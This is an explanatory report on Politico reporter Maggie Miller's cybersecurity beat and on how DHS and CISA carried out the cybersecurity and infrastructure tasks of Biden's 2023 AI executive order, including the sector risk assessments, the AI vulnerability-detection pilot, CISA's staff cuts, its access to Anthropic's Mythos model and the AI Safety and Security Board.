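# Maggie Miller and Politico on the cybersecurity side of Biden's AI executive order and Homeland Security's AI work

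## Maggie Miller's beat and what the 2023 order asked of Homeland Security

Maggie Miller is an American journalist who covers cybersecurity for Politico, a Washington-area news organisation. She graduated from American University in 2017 and joined the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity the same year. There she wrote mainly about election security, self-driving vehicles, rules for internet-connected devices and cyber debates in Congress (Roush, 2019, *The Hill hires Miller to cover cybersecurity*). The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, hired her in May 2019. Her last day there was 29 December 2021, according to Talking Biz News, a site about journalists' job moves, and she joined Politico in January 2022. She has since regularly covered foreign hacking and federal cyber policy. In October 2024, she spoke at length about Iran's hack of the Trump campaign and the state of American voting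 machines on the security company Forcepoint's podcast, *Understanding Cyber Threats in Elections and Infrastructure with Maggie Miller* (2024). In 2026, she appeared on LiveNOW, Fox's streaming news service, still as Politico's cybersecurity reporter.

The AI policy most relevant to this beat is Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. This one applied to nearly every department, and Hendrix (2023), in *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*, judged that the Department of Homeland Security had perhaps the longest list of tasks.

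### The department and its vocabulary

Congress assembled the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of September 2001. The department has more than 260,000 staff, and its responsibilities include airport screening, the border agencies and disaster relief. Alejandro Mayorkas led it from 2021 to January 2025. One of its parts, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. GovEvents, a trade site, describes CISA as the operational lead on federal cybersecurity and the national coordinator for infrastructure security.

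The 2023 order uses the definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers systems and assets so vital that losing them would badly harm national security, the economy or public health. The government sorts them into 16 sectors, including energy, water, transport and finance. Each sector has a federal department responsible for its security, called a sector risk management agency, or sector agency. The Treasury is the sector agency for finance, for example, and the Department of Energy is the one for energy. DHS is the sector agency for several sectors.

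On the Forcepoint podcast, Miller gave an example of the label's practical effects. DHS put election systems on the list shortly before President Obama left office, which was very controversial at the time. Election officials "on both sides of the equation" have since told her it was a good decision because it brought attention and resources.

### What Miller herself wrote about AI

Only a little of Politico's early AI coverage can safely be attributed to Miller. The clearest case is her report from the Halifax International Security Forum, an annual meeting of officials, officers and activists from democracies, which she attended in Nova Scotia in November 2023. It ran in Politico's Weekly Cybersecurity newsletter on 20 November. Gedeon (2023) wrote that issue, *AI seeps into international democracy conference*, with help from Miller and Caitlin Oprysko, and credited the Halifax reporting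 to Miller.

Miller found that AI was on the forum's programme but was mostly a minor part of the discussion. A panel on innovation discussed AI, and there were dinner and breakfast sessions on it. AI had not been on the programme since at least 2019, including the year before, when the forum met days ahead of ChatGPT's release. But Russia's war in Ukraine and the fighting between Israel and Hamas took up most of the three days.

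Two Republican senators in Miller's story differed on how often AI came up. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the senior Republican on the Senate's military cyber subcommittee, said at a press conference that every meeting had contained "some element of artificial intelligence". Jim Risch of Idaho, who co-led the congressional delegation, said he had not had a single conversation about it. Both could be right, since a senator who works on military cyber policy is likely to hear more about AI than one who works on foreign policy. Their accounts are still a useful indication of how much attention AI was getting three weeks after Biden signed the order, which the newsletter item doesn't mention.

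Miller also wrote other items from Halifax in the same issue that were closer to her usual beat. A NATO official told her the alliance was arranging for member states to pay private firms to defend Ukraine's networks, because the companies could not keep doing it for free. A Taiwanese official told her that China was already attempting a "digital invasion" of the island, and that Taiwan hoped to beat China on AI capabilities.

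Miller's colleagues wrote other Politico coverage of AI. In the newsletter of 1 May 2023, Sakellariadis (2023), in *How hackers are saving AI*, reported from a security conference in San Francisco on how government cyber officials and hackers were approaching AI. Miller is credited with helping on that issue, but nothing links her to the AI item. Seven months later, Robertson (2023) discussed the order in another Politico newsletter, in *A security loophole in Biden’s AI executive order*.

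Searches for Miller's byline alongside AI, CISA or the department's AI advisory board found no article by her on the 2023 order. Such articles may exist, since much of her work, including the full Halifax story, is available only to Politico's paying subscribers. The newsletters circulate as blog reposts.

### Politico's preview and the signed text

Politico had a draft of the order, more than 100 pages long, before Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Gedeon (2023), with help from John Sakellariadis, described the draft to readers of Weekly Cybersecurity that day in *The problem with Starlink in Gaza*, an issue named for its lead item on internet access in Gaza. Miller has no credit on the issue.

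Most of the preview matches the text of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Gedeon reported that regulators would have three months to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, and the signed order gives them 90 days. He also reported that operators would get guidelines built on existing security advice and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That framework is a voluntary method for handling AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The order includes these guidelines and the pilot projects he described, in which DHS and the Defense Department would use AI to find and fix flaws in government software within six months.

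Gedeon's account differs from the signed order on the advisory committee. He wrote that DHS was expected to have it running in early 2024, but the order sets no date for it, although almost every task around it has a deadline in days. He did not say whether "early 2024" came from the draft or from someone in the administration, so it would be rash to conclude that a deadline was dropped at the last minute.

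The preview said the order would make large cloud providers notify the government whenever a foreign customer rented servers to train a large AI model. The order Biden signed only told the Commerce Department to propose regulations to that effect within 90 days. For AI developers, the signed order goes further than the preview did. Gedeon mentioned regular reports on how companies protect their technology from spies and saboteurs. The order also calls for the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities.

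The preview said the order "paves the way" for new federal cyber rules in sectors "like hospitals, gas pipelines and the electric grid". That is a fair description of the order's direction, but the grid is an awkward example because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves the grid's mandatory reliability standards, is an independent agency. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators, so Biden could only encourage them to consider acting.

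### The tasks and their deadlines

Section 4.3 of the order covers the DHS work on infrastructure and cybersecurity, and section 4.4 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The dates in the table are calculated from the day the order was signed.

| Task | Responsible body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of AI in each critical infrastructure sector | Regulators and sector agencies, coordinating with the CISA director and reporting to DHS | 90 days (28 January 2024), then at least yearly |
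| Write safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators | DHS, with Commerce, sector agencies and other regulators | 180 days (27 April 2024) |
| Take steps to make the guidelines, or parts of them, mandatory | National security adviser and White House budget director, consulting DHS | 240 days after the guidelines are complete |
| Set up an AI Safety and Security Board | DHS | None |
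| Run a pilot using AI to find and fix flaws in government software | DHS for civilian systems, Defense for national security systems | 180 days (27 April 2024) |
| Report on the pilot's results | DHS and Defense, separately | 270 days (26 July 2024) |
| Evaluate how AI could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and report to the president | DHS, consulting Energy and the White House science office | 180 days (27 April 2024) |
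| Develop a way to stress-test the screening of synthetic DNA orders | DHS | 180 days after the science office's screening framework, then yearly reports |

CISA has a smaller role in this text than its reputation might suggest. Sections 4.3 and 4.4 mention it once, in the first task, which assigns its director the risks that cut across sectors. Everything else goes to the secretary of homeland security, who could delegate work to CISA.

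The order told regulators and sector agencies to assess the risks of AI in their own sectors and send the results to the secretary of Homeland Security, though Hendrix's list has the secretary leading the assessments. DHS had to assess only the sectors in its own charge. Each assessment was to look at how using AI might expose a system to breakdowns, physical attack or cyber attack, and to consider remedies. The arrangement is sensible enough, since the Energy Department knows more about power stations than DHS does. But it meant that DHS depended in part on other departments' work, with only three months between the first assessments and its own deadline for guidelines.

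The step towards binding rules is potentially the most forceful part of section 4.3, but summaries differ on how strong it is. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, describe agencies being brought together to "consider mandating" the guidelines. The order is firmer, requiring agencies to "develop and take steps" for the government to mandate them. But it then allows the government to mandate only "appropriate portions" of the guidelines, or to take "other appropriate action" instead of regulating, which gave a reluctant agency plenty of room to do less.

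The schedule was also long. If DHS finished the guidelines on its deadline, the 240 days that followed would end on 23 December 2024, four weeks before the end of Biden's term. Agencies usually need many months to take a regulation from proposal to final rule. So even if every deadline were met, the part of the plan that could bind a water company or a hospital would have fallen to the winner of the 2024 election.

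The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was to include experts from companies, universities and government, "as appropriate". It was to advise the secretary and the infrastructure community on security, resilience and response to incidents involving AI, but the order gives it no power over anyone.

The order limited the pilot to "critical United States Government software, systems, and networks". DHS had to try out AI tools such as large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and then tell the national security adviser which flaws it had found and fixed and what it had learned about using AI for defence. Accounts of the pilot tend to overstate its scope. Hendrix describes it as repairing critical infrastructure, and Biden, in remarks quoted in GovCIO's *White House Aims to Cut AI Risks to National Security*, spoke of "game-changing cyber protections" for both computers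 and critical infrastructure.

Section 4.4 gave DHS more of a policy role. The department had to consult AI companies, academics, outside evaluators and Energy Department experts on whether AI models could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and on how AI might help counter such threats. Its report to the president had to identify the types of model that might pose a risk and recommend ways to regulate or oversee how developers train, release and use them, including safety tests. This is the only place in the two sections where DHS gets to propose rules for the AI developers themselves. The DNA task addressed the same concern. The executive order sought to have companies that make custom genetic material screen purchases for dangerous sequences, and DHS would test whether the screening worked.

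Other parts of the order gave DHS work on visas for AI specialists, theft of AI-related intellectual property and cooperation with allies on infrastructure. No new law backed any of this work, and Biden said at the time that "we still need Congress to act". Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was impressed by the order's breadth but thought many of its provisions "just scratch the surface".

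### Was DHS the right department to lead?

Some critics doubted from the first week that DHS was fit for the job. Two days after the signing, Hendrix cited reports that a DHS app using facial recognition had failed for Black users, and a Brennan Center study that found the department's automated immigration and customs systems lacked transparency. He suggested that DHS might have to improve its own record before it could reliably lead others.

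Spencer Reynolds, a Brennan Center lawyer and former DHS intelligence counsel, criticized the department's internal oversight in The Hill's *Homeland Security needs far better oversight before it embraces AI*. The civil rights and privacy offices at headquarters had tiny staffs, he wrote, and no power to demand documents from the offices they oversee. Agencies such as Customs and Border Protection mostly had their own oversight units, but those reported to the agency's leadership. In 2020, by his account, officials sometimes excluded the civil rights and privacy staff from overseeing intelligence work on racial justice protesters and journalists.

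DHS had published most of its answer before the order came out. *DHS Announces New Policies and Measures Promoting Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a press release of 14 September, set out a directive requiring the department to test every use of face recognition for bias. Officers could not treat a face match as the sole basis for any enforcement action, and US citizens could opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement. A second policy barred AI systems that make or support decisions based on inappropriate consideration of race, religion, gender or several other traits. Mayorkas also named Eric Hysen the department's first chief AI officer. GovCIO's *DHS Wants to Be an AI Early Adopter* (2023) reports that Robert Silvers, the department's head of policy, told a conference that autumn that DHS should be among the "early and aggressive adopters" of AI and also a leader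 in writing the rules. FEDagent's *DHS Poised to Play Key Role Under Artificial Intelligence Order* quotes Mayorkas as saying, when the order came out, that DHS was "already deploying AI responsibly".

The September rules made real commitments, including a meaningful ban on relying on a face match alone, but they don't resolve Reynolds's concern about weak oversight. The directive assigns the review of new face recognition uses to the privacy office, the civil rights office and the chief information officer, and Reynolds had called two of those three offices too weak to do the job. The opt-out does nothing for non-citizens, the people most exposed to immigration enforcement. In the week of the announcement, MeriTalk reported that Congress's auditors had just criticised DHS and the Justice Department for using facial recognition from 2019 to 2022 without requiring proper staff training.

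Just Security's *National Security Carve Outs Undermine AI Regulations* argued that the order and the draft policy issued with it essentially exempted national security bodies, including significant parts of DHS, from the safeguards on government AI. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center told a Senate forum in December 2023 that the public knew little about the separate rules the administration was drafting for national security AI. In June 2024, *Automating Deportation*, by the immigrant-rights group Mijente, charged that DHS was sidestepping its own AI policies and failing to meet the government's minimum requirements.

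This objection bears more on DHS's own use of AI than on its advice to power companies. One agency in the department can run a bad face recognition app at the border while another, with different staff, writes decent advice for a water utility. But much of the order's programme relied on companies and the public trusting DHS's account of what responsible use looks like, and people who had watched the department at the border had reasons to doubt it.

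The mandate lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a later update to Werner's (2024) *DHS Marks 270 Days Since President Biden's AI Executive Order*. Just Security pointed out that DHS still had to publish an inventory of its own AI uses because a statute and an order from Trump himself required it.

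## How DHS and CISA carried out the order

DHS and CISA finished most of their tasks under the 2023 order on or near deadline, but the quality of the work varied. CISA ran a careful but small test of AI security tools. The first sector risk assessments mostly left out how likely each danger was, so nobody could use them to decide which dangers to tackle first. From early 2025, the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by about a third, shortly before AI models became good enough at hacking to make this work urgent.

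### CISA's roadmap

CISA published a plan for its AI work in November 2023, within weeks of Biden signing the order. In this roadmap, CISA (2023) combined tasks from the order with others it had chosen for itself, under five "lines of effort":

1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work. The agency would keep an inventory of its AI uses, write its own version of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and give staff guidance on generative AI.
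2. Make AI systems secure. CISA would help agencies and companies adopt safer AI software, and would run a flaw in an AI system through the existing process for reporting software vulnerabilities to see whether the process worked.
3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI. A new group, JCDC.AI, would bring AI companies into CISA's existing partnership with industry on cyber defence.
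4. Work with other agencies, foreign governments and the public, mainly by writing joint guidance.
5. Recruit and train people who understand AI.

The roadmap treats AI as another kind of software. CISA argued that earlier software makers had left security to their customers, and that AI developers should build it in from the start, an approach the agency calls "secure by design".

The plan's measures of success were weak. CISA described them as "notional" and admitted that good ones were hard to find. For protecting infrastructure, it proposed counting publications and meetings, which would measure CISA's activity but not whether infrastructure was any safer. CISA did carry out some of the promised activity. On 13 June 2024, it held what its *Artificial Intelligence* web page calls the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on responding to AI security incidents. In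 a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imagined emergency. CISA now labels the roadmap "Archive".

### The sector risk assessments

Nine sector agencies sent DHS their first AI risk assessments in January 2024. They submitted 17, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections, which are officially part of the government facilities sector. The fullest public account of these assessments is *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

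GAO drew six steps for a sound assessment from existing federal guidance. For example, if water companies use AI to decide how much chlorine to add, the assessors first write down their method and sources, and second, record this use of AI. Third, they identify what could go wrong by naming a threat (such as a hacker), a vulnerability (the system relies on its sensors), the likelihood of an attack and the impact if one succeeds. Fourth, they combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk, so that a fairly likely event that could poison a town ranks above a very likely one that only wastes chlorine. Fifth, they list safeguards, such as a manual override, and sixth, they match each safeguard to the risk it would reduce.

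The assessments did well on description and badly on judgement:

| Step | Assessments that completed it | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | 2 did so partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | – |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify safeguards | 16 of 17 | 1 did not |
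| Match safeguards to risks | 0 of 17 | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

Most of the problems arose because only one assessment estimated likelihood, which is needed to determine the level of risk. GAO thought this also helped explain why so few agencies matched safeguards to risks. GAO did not identify the sectors behind particular findings because the assessments may contain sensitive information.

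The agencies had some good excuses. They told GAO that the order's 90-day deadline was too short and that they had little data on how their sectors were using AI. CISA officials also cited a lack of historical data, and it is hard to estimate the probability of a kind of attack that has rarely happened. But GAO also blamed the instructions. Most agencies said they had followed the guidance and template that DHS issued in late 2023. In those documents, DHS had not asked for likelihood, a level of risk or a match between safeguards and risks, but GAO assessed the agencies partly on these points.

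The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and reported that their sectors were mostly applying it to jobs that were already partly automated. CISA compared the findings across sectors, and DHS drew on that analysis for its April 2024 guidelines.

CISA sent out a better template in August 2024, asking agencies to define specific threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and safeguards, link safeguards to particular uses of AI, and put some numbers or rankings on the risks. The template still did not fully cover likelihood, so agencies could not use it to properly determine the level of risk. CISA was planning more guidance, but GAO could not establish whether it would go to every sector agency or only to the sectors that CISA led.

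In December 2024, GAO recommended that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps in its guidance and share the improved version with every sector agency. DHS agreed and set a target date of 31 March 2025. The second round of assessments was due at the end of January, so the improved guidance would have come too late for it even if DHS had met its target. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, which ended its requirement for yearly AI assessments. A 2021 law still requires sector agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general terms.

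Official statements from 2024 emphasized completed work. In a release on 29 April marking 180 days since the order, DHS (2024) quoted Mayorkas on the administration's "unprecedented progress". GAO agrees that the sector agencies submitted their assessments as required. Both accounts are accurate, but the order's deadlines required only that agencies submit a document. The gaps in the assessments became public almost eleven months after the first ones, a month before Biden left office.

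### The pilot and the weapons report

CISA ran the civilian half of the order's pilot on finding software flaws with AI. According to its fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, CISA compared security products that used AI, especially large language models, with products that did not. It tested them from late 2023 to early 2024, in security assessments of other federal bodies' networks and in a controlled environment. To finish in time, it considered only products available by the end of 2023 and tasks where it could clearly check whether a tool was right.

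CISA found that AI was most useful as a supplement to existing tools. Some products took analysts a long time to learn and offered an improvement that "may be negligible". Some also behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to diagnose. DHS delivered the report to the White House on 26 July 2024, the day it was due.

These findings are sober, even though CISA had a strong incentive to announce a success. But its fact sheet does not name the products or include any figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the differences were. The order had also asked about fixing flaws, but all three published findings are about finding them or using the tools. The results dated quickly as evidence about AI, and two years later CISA was using a far stronger model to search government code.

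The report on AI and weapons of mass destruction was ready by the April release. DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote it after consulting other agencies, academics and companies. The order had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing AI models. DHS said the report recommended steps to reduce the threat, but cautiously described it as a guide to "potential" further policy by other agencies. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, stressed how new the technology was and spoke of "longer-term objectives".

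### Hiring AI experts

In February 2024, DHS launched the AI Corps, a campaign to recruit 50 AI specialists. Thousands applied. By June, DHS had named the first ten, including a former Google manager who had worked on election misinformation at YouTube, a machine learning specialist who had founded health start-ups, and the former chief technology officer of the US Naval Observatory. Michael Boyce, who had helped write the order's section on government use of generative AI, became the Corps' director. He said it would become the largest civilian AI team in the federal government.

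The recruits were to work across the department, on fentanyl trafficking, child sexual abuse and immigration services as well as infrastructure and cybersecurity. So even a full Corps of 50 would have met only part of CISA's needs.

CISA appointed its first chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, in early August 2024. According to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024), she had been a senior adviser at the agency since 2023, had helped write the roadmap and run the tabletop exercise, and had led the pilot. She was an obvious choice, but it was risky for so much of the agency's AI work to depend on one person. She left in 2025, and by May 2026 CISA had not replaced her.

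### The cuts

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts, layoffs and resignations. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the agency lost more than a thousand people, including important experts on AI security. McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the administration had asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and that Congress reduced the cut to around $300 million.

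Trump's dislike of the agency goes back to the 2020 election. He fired its first director, Chris Krebs, for publicly affirming that the vote was secure. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking as saying that when the president hears "CISA" he thinks of Krebs and not of chemical plants or dams. That is one anonymous source, but Trump also signed a memorandum about Krebs in April 2025 that, in McKay's words, effectively portrayed him as a threat to national security.

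In late August 2026, CISA cut six kinds of security assessment that its regional staff had offered infrastructure operators for free. The agency said the services were redundant. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told McKay that some water utilities he had met with two years earlier had about a dozen employees, one of whom did cybersecurity in his spare time. A free assessment may be the only one a utility that small gets.

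### Access to Mythos

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that more than 40 companies and organisations had the model but CISA did not. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spy agency, was using it, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA was related to CISA's delay in getting access.

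CISA got access to Mythos about two months after the others. In June, officials discussed making the agency the hub for Mythos scans across the federal government, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). On 17 June, DiMolfetta reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) that the agency had received the model about a week earlier but still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

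By early July, CISA was using Mythos to scan government code for bugs that spies or criminals could exploit, three people familiar with the matter told Raphael Satter of Reuters. One said the scanning was done by the Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests security across government. Two said the scans had already found a large number of vulnerabilities, though Reuters could not establish how serious they were. The work is close to the pilot described in the 2023 order, and Mythos finds flaws well enough to justify the effort.

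### The June 2026 order

Trump signed his own order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order requires the secretary of homeland security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get AI security tools. One way to do this is through binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily share software flaws and fixes, and a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking.

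On paper, CISA has a substantial role in this. The Brennan Center notes that the agency shares responsibility for the classified tests with the Treasury and the NSA. Under a draft that Axios described in May, CISA would also have helped the Treasury set up the clearinghouse. Even that would have been a smaller role than its traditional one as the central agency for finding flaws and warning people about them. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the White House said in July it would formally bring AI developers and essential service providers together to share such information.

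The two presidents' orders overlap more than their politics suggest. Both rely on DHS to help infrastructure operators, and both call for using AI to find software flaws. They differ most on what they make mandatory. Biden's order envisaged making parts of DHS's safety guidelines compulsory. Trump's order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing an AI model, and the early access it seeks for the government is voluntary.

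### The White House task force

By October 2026, the White House had also created an AI task force whose work included cybersecurity. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. A month later the agency was still missing, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Geller specifies that CISA "has been left out of public discussions" about the task force, so its staff may still be contributing in private.

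The absence matters because the task force has begun working in CISA's area. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that in November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. The law behind cyber information-sharing was due to expire the following month. Security teams at banks and power companies have often looked to CISA for this kind of intelligence, and an industry source told Axios in May that the cuts had made it harder to know whom to call there.

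Authority was also moving towards the White House. Sabin (2026) reported in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had also become acting national cyber director. He also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which appears to be the same task force. A former CISA official thought the change could give him more influence over federal cybersecurity. A senior administration official said Clayton would hold the post only until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, and that his existing jobs overlapped with cybersecurity.

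### Can a smaller CISA do the job?

The administration argues that cybersecurity no longer needs to run through one agency. White House spokesperson Liz Huston described a "whole-of-government approach" to Sabin. Officials have given the national cyber director more influence over policy and moved some programmes to states and local governments. They also say that private companies lead in AI and that the government should work with them, in contrast to what the White House calls Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Axios noted that some experts had doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts.

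Former officials mostly object that nobody has taken over what CISA used to do. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the DHS office that became CISA, told Axios that the agency should be helping to write the plan for AI threats instead of waiting for "marching orders". Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but now lacked the "bench strength" to do so. Jen Easterly, who ran the agency under Biden, wanted it to have the power to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix the worst flaws before attackers found them.

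Lewis went further and told McKay that CISA was no longer functional. That seems too strong, since in July CISA was using Mythos to find bugs in government code. But those scans protect federal systems and do little for a small water company. The critics have a stronger case on local infrastructure, where CISA has withdrawn help and the AI tools promised in the June order need someone to deliver them.

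The administration now appears to accept that it cut too far, at least for some jobs. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told lawmakers in April that his resources were "more limited than I would like", though after the June order he insisted that the agency was ready to take a leading role. By late November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and he planned at least 600 more hires. Yet Trump's 2027 budget proposal would give the agency about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called the combination "deeply confused". Axios put the proposed cut at up to $707 million and 766 jobs, evidently using a different baseline.

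CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His first choice, Sean Plankey, withdrew. The second, Michael LoSapio, is the top security executive at the data company Palantir, and a CISA spokesperson praised his technical expertise and real-world experience. Geller (2026) reported in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that LoSapio avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities at his confirmation hearing on 19 November. Senators from both parties opposed his nomination.

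## The AI Safety and Security Board

The 2023 order also required Mayorkas to set up an advisory board on AI and infrastructure. He announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024, with 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The Board helped write one framework for infrastructure. The Trump administration closed the Board less than eleven months after the announcement. Miller has no known by-line on the Board. Reporters at FedScoop, The Record and the Associated Press covered the launch, and DHS set out the rules in official notices.

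### Legal basis and powers

Mayorkas created the Board under Biden's 2023 order and section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the secretary set up advisory committees, according to the Department of Homeland Security's Federal Register notice *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). Section 871 didn't depend on the order, so in principle the Board could outlive it.

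Mayorkas also exempted the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, citing the sensitivity of the subject. The 1972 law normally requires such committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their papers. There is a decent case for the exemption, since a company is unlikely to describe a weakness in a pipeline's control system at a public meeting. But it also meant that the public would learn only what DHS and the members chose to disclose.

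The Board could only give the secretary information, advice and recommendations. It could not issue rules, inspect companies or demand documents. According to the DHS announcement reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), the Board would also advise infrastructure operators, other companies and the broader public. In practice, that depended on the secretary publishing the advice.

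The secretary had firm control of the Board. He chaired it without a vote, picked the vice chair, appointed the members and could dismiss any of them. Members were to serve two-year terms, renewable twice, and meet every quarter. The rules allowed up to 35 members besides the secretary, and Mayorkas left 13 of those seats empty.

All the members served as "representatives", meaning people who speak for an outside interest. Under the notice, they could not be appointed as special government employees, who are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. So Altman was there to present the view of an AI company and was not expected to be neutral.

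### The 22 members

DHS published the members' names and jobs but did not divide them into groups. A rough division looks like this:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| AI, software and chip companies (10) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Lisa Su (AMD), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Chuck Robbins (Cisco) |
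| Infrastructure and defence companies (3) | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Public officials (3) | Arati Prabhakar (White House science office), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle) |
| Civil rights and civil liberties groups (3) | Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology) |
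| Academics and researchers (3) | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) |

In a report published by The Independent as *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and others join government AI safety board* (2024), the Associated Press observed that "corporate executives dominate" the Board. They held 13 of the 22 seats, not counting Chowdhury, who was also a chief executive. More notably, few of them ran infrastructure. The Board had many members who sold AI but very few who would be accountable when it failed in a control room. DHS promised that the Board would help transport providers, internet providers and the operators of pipelines and power grids, yet only three executives came from outside the technology industry, and none of those three ran a power grid, a water utility, a hospital or a bank.

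Mayorkas said he was personally involved in choosing the members. On the press call announcing them, he called it "very important to bring key developers of this extraordinarily powerful tool" onto the Board, and cited their experience and their influence over the technology's direction. He praised Moore and Harrell as officials who were already thinking about how to use AI and limit its risks. When reporters raised criticism of Altman, Mayorkas said he had felt "no hesitation" about appointing him, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*.

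The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* described him as "tightlipped" about what DHS was doing to defend infrastructure against AI or use AI to protect it. He promised to explain the Board's goals more fully later.

### The meetings

The Board first met on Monday 6 May 2024. Mayorkas described the meeting the next day at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity event in San Francisco. He said members discussed both how AI affects infrastructure security and how DHS's own use of AI affects civil rights. According to The Record's *Mayorkas*, he told the audience and reporters that several members had warned that AI could perpetuate "implicit bias". The members also began planning defences against malicious uses of AI and its unintended effects.

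GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reports that Mayorkas concluded from the meeting that civil rights were "part and parcel of safety". He also thought the Board could play a "very, very significant role" in bringing countries' approaches to AI closer together, because its members ran international companies.

This is a chairman's friendly summary of a closed meeting, but it gives some evidence that the civil rights members weren't token appointments, since their subject took up a good part of what he chose to report.

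DHS published its guidelines for infrastructure operators in April 2024, a week before this meeting, so the Board as a body can't have shaped them. The Board's contribution came in November 2024, when it backed the framework DHS released that month. A quarterly schedule would have allowed two or three more meetings before Biden left office, but searches found no dated record of any.

### Companies advising on their own products

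ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* quotes Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer and security researcher at the software security company AppOmni. He liked the idea of a forum where DHS, infrastructure operators and AI companies could share what they knew, and he wanted the Board to write a practical standard for how companies should handle AI security. But he also saw "a large conflict of interest".

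Thacker worried that companies that sell access to closed models would have a reason to call open models unsafe when advising the government on safety. Open models, which anyone can download and run, compete with theirs, and a warning from DHS would push customers towards the closed ones. Chris McKay's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders* warned more broadly of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who are supposed to oversee it.

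Mayorkas answered that the developers knew the technology best and had the most power over it. That is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't explain why they needed so many seats. The better defence is that the Board had little power. It could not stop a water company from using an open model, and Mayorkas could ignore its advice.

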